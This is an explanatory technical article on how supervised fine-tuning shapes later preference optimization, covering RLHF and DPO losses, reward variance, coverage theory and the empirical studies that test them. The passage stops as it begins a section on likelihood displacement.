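# How supervised fine-tuning shapes later preference optimization

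## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization each do?

Developers usually turn a language model into a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of example responses written by people or other models. Finally, preference optimization trains the model on judgments about which of several responses is better. Because this last stage starts from the model produced by SFT, the data, length and end point of SFT can all help or hinder it.

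SFT and preference optimization change a model's response to the same prompt in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", because the text could plausibly be a list of questions. After SFT, the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." If the SFT model is sampled twice, it might give that sentence once and three paragraphs on the history of Paris the other time. Both responses are correct, but a labeler who picks the short one provides a new kind of information, a ranking of two responses the model already produces. Preference optimization then makes the short answer more likely.

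The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that a demonstration can show a concise answer, while a preference pair also records a longer answer that was judged worse. The label means only that the chosen response was better than the alternative. It may not be the only good answer, and it may even contain an error. Comparisons are most useful when judging a response is easier than writing one, as with tone, length or how firmly to refuse. SFT doesn't mathematically have to come first, but without it much of the comparison data would be used to teach the model to answer at all.

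Many developers now go beyond these two stages and add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a math or coding problem. Lambert also describes 2026 recipes that train several specialist models from a shared SFT model and then distill them into one.

### The four loss functions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the SFT loss as

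$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and training raises the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. The formula includes no competing responses. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of $y$ lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss does not specify which of them should fall most.

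Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a reward model next. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further set of prompts, and every ranking broke down into pairs. The reward model is a language model altered to output one number, and it learns from the pairs through

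$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score, and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that the labeler picks either response, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Only differences matter in it, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

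The model then trains against those scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the responses that earn reward are the model's own samples. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own samples, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward. A large $\beta$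 therefore keeps the model close to its SFT behavior, while a small one lets it move further from that behavior to increase reward. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize the objective.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which lets Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the reward in terms of the model and the reference. The result is a loss on pairs:

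$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ replaces the reward model's score, and it rises as a response becomes more likely under the model relative to the reference. The other symbols are the same as before. At the first step the model and the reference are usually identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, on every pair, however good or bad the SFT model is. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.626.

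### Four roles for one checkpoint

An SFT checkpoint is the saved state of the model at some point in supervised fine-tuning. In preference optimization, it can supply the starting weights of the model being trained, serve as the reference model, generate the responses that labelers compare, and provide the initial weights of the reward model.

InstructGPT used SFT models in all four roles. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model with PPO and applied a KL penalty at every token for diverging from the original SFT model. They took most of their comparison data from SFT models, with some from PPO models, and describe starting the reward model from an SFT model with its output layer removed. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for the policy of 175 billion, so the same network need not fill every role.

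Offline DPO uses preference pairs collected before training begins. In the standard version, the SFT model generates the pairs and also serves as the starting point and reference model. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that detect software vulnerabilities, does this by sampling eight responses per query from the SFT model and pairing good ones with bad. Many developers reuse public pairs instead. When the model that generated those pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a reference model to the chosen responses, which amounts to a further round of SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes reasoning models trained on pairs that the SFT checkpoint did not generate. The chosen responses come from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Some DPO variants, such as SimPO, also drop the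 reference model. When they are used with pairs from other models, the SFT checkpoint directly influences preference optimization only through the starting weights.

Online DPO builds its preference pairs from responses generated during training. In the version described by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model produces two responses at each step and another language model picks the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a reward model scores several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. The SFT checkpoint generates the first batch of responses, and later versions of the model generate the rest. The reference model can stay fixed throughout, as it does in the experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), where the trained model and the reference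 both start from the SFT checkpoint.

| Role of the SFT checkpoint | RLHF | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes, except in reference-free variants | Usually |
| Source of compared responses | Mostly | Sometimes; other models may write the pairs | At the first step, then the current model |
| Starting point of the reward model | Often | No reward model | Only if a reward model does the judging |

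A poor checkpoint can thus do damage in several ways, and an experiment that swaps checkpoints may change more than one of them at once. The experiment tests the starting weights and the reference model together if the preference pairs stay fixed, but the training data also changes if each checkpoint generates its own pairs.

### Three choices at the supervised stage

"More SFT" or "better SFT" can refer to which examples developers train on, how long and at what learning rate they train, or which checkpoint they pass on to preference optimization.

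*Olmo 3* documents all of these. For data, its developers started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added one category at a time. Adding examples of precise instruction following raised the score on IFEval, a test of that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4, but one of the two coding scores fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The final mix for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had about 2.27 million examples. The developers trained for two epochs (passes through the data) and tried several learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update. They chose a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates as the starting point for DPO, based on benchmark scores and informal questioning.

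The length of SFT varies widely between recipes. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs. Loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one epoch, but further epochs raised both reward-model scores and human ratings, and they picked the final checkpoint by its reward-model score. *Zephyr* (2023), an early success for DPO, trained its 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. The two used different datasets and methods, so comparing them doesn't show which length of SFT is better.

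### Gain and final quality

Suppose a model scores $Q_0$ after SFT and $Q_1$ after the next stage. The gain is $Q_1 - Q_0$, and the final quality is $Q_1$. Claims that some kind of SFT "prepares a model well" are often based on the gain, even though users only use the final model. A model with a low $Q_0$ has more room to improve, so a large gain may reflect little more than a low starting score.

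In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one vision-language model on different sets of 2,000 examples, which varied in how many tool calls each tool-using example contained. They then trained each copy with identical reinforcement learning, using a verifiable reward given only for a correct final answer. With tools available, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7% for the model fine-tuned on single-call examples, and from 43.5% to 66.2% for the one fine-tuned on examples with four or more calls. The second model gained almost three times as much but still finished slightly lower.

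The final gap is only 1.4 points, and which model started weaker depends on the test. With tools switched off, the many-call model scored higher both before reinforcement learning (63.5% against 59.7%) and after it (68.9% against 67.7%). Its initial weakness was mostly in using tools, and reinforcement learning addressed this largely by making tool use rare, cutting the share of responses with a tool call from 51% to 5%.

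$Q_0$ can be just as misleading. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics and varied the SFT data separately from the number of epochs and the learning rate. The model with the best score after SFT was typically not the best after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one set of runs from Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT accounted for 43% of the variation in the final score. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a reweighted SFT loss that may not beat ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning, but gives better results after the same amount of it, again with verifiable rewards.

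### How researchers measure the result

Chat models are usually evaluated by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to an opponent's. A win rate against a model's own SFT checkpoint measures its improvement over that checkpoint, so two models that each beat their own checkpoints 70% of the time could still differ widely in quality. Comparing final quality requires a common opponent, so Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with the same 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

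Human judges are slow and costly, so many studies use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval is the best-known such test. Longer outputs could inflate its win rates, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. That correlation is based on rankings of whole models, so it is weaker evidence about two checkpoints from the same run. A higher win rate also doesn't imply general improvement. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 50.6%, while accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 94.4% to 92.4%.

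For problems with checkable answers the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the usual estimator. Researchers draw $n$ responses to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 50 correct out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, the formula assumes that the $n$ responses are independent draws for the same prompt.

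Pass@1 measures how reliably a model produces good responses, and pass@k at large $k$ measures whether it can produce them at all. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the others has a pass@k of 0.5 for every $k$. A model that solves each problem half of the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is above 0.99. The second model is a much better starting point for reinforcement learning, because every problem yields some correct samples to reinforce.

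### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the best-controlled evidence on how SFT affects later training uses verifiable rewards, partly because a program can grade millions of answers at low cost. Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU hours on their comparisons, with up to 256 repetitions per evaluation. Verifiable rewards also make poor results easier to diagnose. Training and evaluation both measure correctness, and there is no learned reward model that could be at fault, so a disappointing final score points to the starting checkpoint or the reinforcement learning.

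Preference rewards are noisier. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a reward model only approximates their judgments. Long optimization against the reward model can raise its score while making responses worse, so a checkpoint that lets the reward rise faster is not necessarily better for users.

Correctness rewards also differ from reward-model scores in that they are often just 0 or 1. When all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, a model trained with a group-based algorithm, such as the one in *Olmo 3*, learns nothing from that prompt. This can stop a weak checkpoint from improving on hard mathematics. Reward-model scores are continuous and seldom tie exactly, so RLHF is less likely to stall completely, although small differences between scores may still teach the model little.

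How far a result carries over also depends on the method. Like reinforcement learning on mathematics, RLHF and online DPO learn from the model's own samples, so findings about what a checkpoint can or cannot produce should transfer to them reasonably well. Offline DPO draws no samples during training, and its preference pairs can include responses that the SFT model would almost never write, so the findings need separate testing there.

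## Why does preference optimization depend on what the fine-tuned model already produces?

RLHF mostly shifts probability among responses that the SFT model can already produce, because the exact solution to its objective contains the SFT model's probabilities as a factor. How much training can increase the reward therefore depends on how much rewards vary across the SFT model's responses to a prompt.

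### The optimum of the KL-penalized objective

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can be left out of the notation. RLHF then looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

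$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Gibbs policy. The algebra is the same whether $r$ comes from a reward model or from a program that checks answers.

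The ratio of two responses' probabilities shows how much the reference model matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is a thousand times rarer than another under the SFT model needs a reward 0.69 points higher to become equally likely, or 6.9 points higher with $\beta = 1$. A response with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

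### How much reward there is to gain

The formula also gives the increase in mean reward. Let $\pi_s$ be the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{s\,r(y)}$, which moves from the SFT model at $s = 0$ to the optimum at $s = 1/\beta$. Differentiating its mean reward with respect to $s$ gives the variance of the reward under $\pi_s$, so the total gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \int_0^{1/\beta} \text{Var}_{\pi_s}(r)\,ds \;\approx\; \frac{\text{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}{\beta}$$

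The approximation holds when the penalty is strong, because $\pi_s$ then stays close to the SFT model and the variance barely changes. If all of the SFT model's responses to a prompt receive the same reward, the gain is zero for any $\beta$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. A broad SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, for a mean reward of 0.70. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which rescale to probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The mean reward rises to about 1.35.

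A narrow SFT model gives the same responses probabilities of 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01. Its mean reward is 0.97, so it looks clearly better before preference optimization. But its optimum has probabilities of about 0.015, 0.958 and 0.027, and a mean reward of only 1.01. The approximation predicts gains equal to the reward variances, which are 0.61 for the earlier model and 0.05 for this one. These are close to the true gains of 0.65 and 0.04.

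A real language model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts, so each of the three responses is better understood as a group of texts with equal reward. The calculation is the same for groups.

Best-of-N sampling shows the same reversal without training or $\beta$. It draws several responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four draws, the mean reward is about 1.53 for the broad model and 1.04 for the narrow one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's coverage as one divided by the probability of an optimal response, averaged over prompts. Lower is better, and coverage here is 5 for the broad model and 100 for the narrow one. They show that the probability that best-of-N fails to return an optimal response is at most the coverage divided by $N$. The broad model needs 11 draws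 for a 90% chance of producing the best response at least once, and the narrow one needs 230.

A smaller $\beta$ can offset the narrow model's disadvantage, raising the mean reward of its optimum to 1.36 at $\beta = 0.25$ and almost 2 at $\beta = 0.1$. But a small $\beta$ is risky with a learned reward model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum puts more than 99% of the probability on a response that the SFT model wrote 1% of the time. If the comparison data came from that SFT model, the reward model has seen few such responses, and Xiong and colleagues explain that its scores for them stop tracking true quality. Verifiable rewards largely avoid this problem. With either kind of reward, the formula describes only where training should end, not how long it takes to get there.

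### Why low reward variance slows training

RLHF usually approaches the optimum by policy gradient. The model samples responses, and each update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number (a logit) per response, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The slope of the mean reward with respect to the logit of response $y$ is then

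$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

For the best response in the example, this is $0.20 \times 1.30 = 0.26$ in the broad model and $0.01 \times 1.03 \approx 0.010$ in the narrow one. At the start of training, the update toward the best response is therefore about 25 times smaller in the narrow model, even when the gradient is known exactly.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for models that generate text token by token. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the mean reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1. Then

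$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\Big(\text{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's logits, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. As that standard deviation goes to zero, so does the gradient for the prompt, whether the mean reward is high or low.

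The proof splits the responses into two groups, according to whether their reward is more than a cutoff $c$ away from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses beyond the cutoff have a total probability of at most $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The other responses have nearly equal rewards. A constant reward produces no gradient, because raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others with the same reward, so these responses contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes the two contributions add up to the bound.

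The upper bound can be loose. From the broad model to the narrow one, it falls by a factor of 2.3 if $L$ and $\gamma$ stay the same, while the actual gradient in the three logits falls by a factor of nine. Razin and colleagues show that PPO has the same problem, since its gradient matches the ordinary one at the start of each iteration. Optimizers such as Adam don't solve it either, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with little reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. SFT avoids the problem because minimizing its loss directly raises the probability of a given response, even one the model would rarely produce.

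### The early experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theorem on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 for two datasets and T5-base for the other five, both small models released in 2019. The rewards were automatic scores, not human feedback. Most measured overlap with a reference text, and one dataset used a learned sentiment classifier.

In three of the seven datasets, NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, many prompts had near-zero reward variance and a low mean reward under the pretrained model. The worst affected were NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, and ToTTo, where it describes a table in one sentence. The pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its responses earned the same poor score. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone left the mean training reward at about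 0.10, where it had started. SFT alone raised it to 0.49, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not improve on plain reinforcement learning.

The results within datasets also fit the theorem. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 for both. Most IMDB prompts with low variance already had high rewards, so neither method could raise them much.

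Those correlations could also arise because the model never sampled a good response. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. For a tenth of the examples, they then rewarded a label that the network had not learned to give. Reinforcement learning failed to reach high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT learned them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning, but at most as fast as $\log(1/\text{STD})$ for SFT. For a standard deviation of 0.01, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constants.

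If SFT helps mainly by restoring reward variance, a small amount should be enough, and on some datasets it was. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues used 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the usual SFT steps, and reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The number of prompts with near-zero reward variance also fell considerably. This is good evidence that a little SFT can let reinforcement learning make progress when the model doesn't yet attempt the task. It is weaker evidence about chat models, partly because the reward measured overlap with reference answers, which favors training on those same answers.

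### Later results with learned reward models

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the theory to the full RLHF objective with its KL penalty. A small initial gradient might not matter if it grew quickly during training. They proved that it can't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. The time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

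$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

when the SFT model is the starting point. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. Their experiments on standard RLHF datasets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory, so the effect isn't confined to GPT-2 and T5 or to text-overlap rewards.

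They also showed that reward variance depends on both the checkpoint and the reward model. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training slow, because accuracy only measures whether it ranks responses correctly, not how far apart it scores them. A checkpoint that seems to have stopped improving may therefore need a different reward model rather than different SFT. Comparing variance across reward models requires first putting their scores on a common scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

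None of this proves that high reward variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning models, proves that for a small enough step, the expected gain on a prompt is at least a constant times its reward variance. But the theorem assumes that the squared gradient is at least proportional to the variance, which is most of what one would want to prove. High variance can also come from differences that users don't care about, such as answer length when the reward model scores longer answers higher.

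### Too little and too much SFT

Together, the optimum and the gradient results suggest that either too little or too much SFT can hinder preference optimization. If the model gets too little, nearly all its responses to a prompt may be poor. Too much SFT may make the responses nearly identical, or leave them with different wording but the same middling reward. Reward variance is low in both cases. The table adds an undertrained model to the earlier example, again with $\beta = 1$.

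| SFT model | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Mean reward before | Reward variance | Initial push on the best response | Mean reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Broad | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.260 | 1.35 |
| Narrow | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 1.01 |

This is an inference from the mathematics, and it needs testing in experiments that vary the amount of SFT. The evidence so far is much stronger for models with too little SFT, which the GRUE experiments examined. Razin and colleagues doubted that language models often become nearly deterministic. Reward variance can be low even when a model isn't nearly deterministic, since many different texts can earn similar scores, but whether ordinary SFT reduces variance enough to matter is an empirical question. Low variance is also harmless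 if the responses are already as good as they can be.

A good starting checkpoint may not be enough either, because reinforcement learning can destroy coverage that SFT provided. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem with one prompt, in which the initial model gives the optimal response a probability of at least one in six. When they applied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients, the mean reward rose steadily while the probability of the optimal response fell to almost zero. Recovering to within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward took a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The gradient for each response's logit is proportional to that response's current probability, so a common second-best response can take probability away from a rarer best one.

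A KL penalty toward the initial model didn't prevent this. A penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement pulled the model back only after the damage was done. Huang and colleagues address this by regularly resetting the reference model to the latest version of the model being trained, which allows a strong penalty in each round. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds have the same exact optimum as a single round with $\beta/k$. Four rounds at $\beta = 1$ would take the narrow model in the table to 1.36, and ten would take it to almost 2.

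Resetting the reference model lets the policy move further from the SFT checkpoint, but staying near that checkpoint also keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model can judge. Xiong and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference throughout, and point out that methods that repeatedly update the reference end up optimizing the reward without a lasting KL penalty. Resets therefore look safer with verifiable rewards than with learned ones.

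### Can DPO learn from responses the model would never sample?

The arguments about policy gradients don't apply directly to offline DPO, which draws no samples during training. At the first step, when the model equals the reference, the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

No term in this expression gets smaller when the responses are rare under the SFT model. A developer can take pairs from a stronger model, as the Olmo 3 team did, and the SFT model will learn from them through DPO even if its own responses all receive the same reward.

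The same problem occurs when the SFT model generates the response pairs. Two responses drawn from the broad model in the example have different rewards 62% of the time, compared with about 10% for the narrow model, so most comparisons of the narrow model's responses would give DPO no information about quality.

Pairs from elsewhere avoid that waste, but the reference model still matters because DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, which depends on the reference probabilities. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked what the reference model must cover to guarantee that each method comes close to that optimum. They assume that the reference model generates the preference data and that each method learns rewards accurately on average over those responses.

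For DPO they need global coverage. For every policy $\pi$ that training could return, and every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The shortfall from the optimum is then at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in the learned reward. Online RLHF needs the same kind of bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. The constant for local coverage is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

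Their counterexample shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, so all the preference data compares the first two. If DPO underestimates both of their rewards by 0.01, with $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities fall to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the correct values. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, and that difference is still correct. But because the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the true objective is minus infinity.

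RLHF calculates the KL penalty on the model's own samples, so any sample of the third response would incur an enormous penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, Song and colleagues prove that the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $2R/\beta$. The scores must be bounded, because a reward model that gave the third response an unlimited score would make RLHF fail too. The guarantee also assumes that RLHF finds the optimum for its learned reward, which low reward variance can prevent within a realistic training time.

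A softmax model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but the constant can be too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large if training could return any policy. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that DPO needs data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which no real dataset does. DPO often works anyway, so these worst-case results can't describe what usually happens. The counterexample shows that a bad solution can fit the data, but training won't necessarily find it.

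Broad coverage isn't a complete safeguard either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward despite global coverage and unlimited data. In this example, the model can't represent every possible policy, and the outcome depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The theorem of Song and colleagues assumes that DPO has already learned accurate rewards. The example shows that this assumption can fail, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

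### What happens beyond the data

Generalization probably contributes a lot to DPO's success in practice, since a network that learns what makes one response better can apply this to responses it has never seen. Song and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 features that determined its reward. The preference data covered 50 of them but not the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of that unseen best response, even as the average probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, they removed the shared features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, with data on half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

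Whether DPO moves probability to good unseen responses or arbitrary ones depends on how well the SFT model's internal features capture response quality. Reward variance and coverage don't measure this directly, so a checkpoint could score well on both and still generalize badly from preference pairs.

Song and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness in DPO with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty calculated on the model's own unlabeled samples. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO achieved a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. It also reduced the KL divergence from the SFT model, which was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These results support the claim that uncontrolled movement away from the reference hurts DPO, at least in this setting.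 HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the same task, so the missing penalty probably isn't the only difference between DPO and RLHF.

Online DPO instead collects new data from the model as it trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this with offline learning from the initial model's samples, under simplifying assumptions about the form of the model. Let $C$ be a coverage number that is higher when a model's samples are less informative about the distinctions that matter for the optimal policy. In the worst case, any offline method needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. Online DPO needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, that is $10{,}000\,C$ against about $4.6\,C$, ignoring constants.

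Online DPO's advantage comes from better data in each round. A sufficiently large first batch moves the model closer to the optimum, so its next samples are more informative, and the improvement compounds. Kim and colleagues note that if another model supplies the offline pairs, its coverage replaces the SFT model's in the bound. Online DPO can't make that substitution on its own because its first batch comes from the SFT checkpoint. The worse that checkpoint's coverage, the larger the first batch has to be before the improvement can begin.

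## How does prior fine-tuning change what DPO does to the probabilities of responses?

DPO trains a model to favor the chosen response in each pair, but it often makes that response less likely. The rejected response's probability usually falls faster, so the gap between the two still widens and the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

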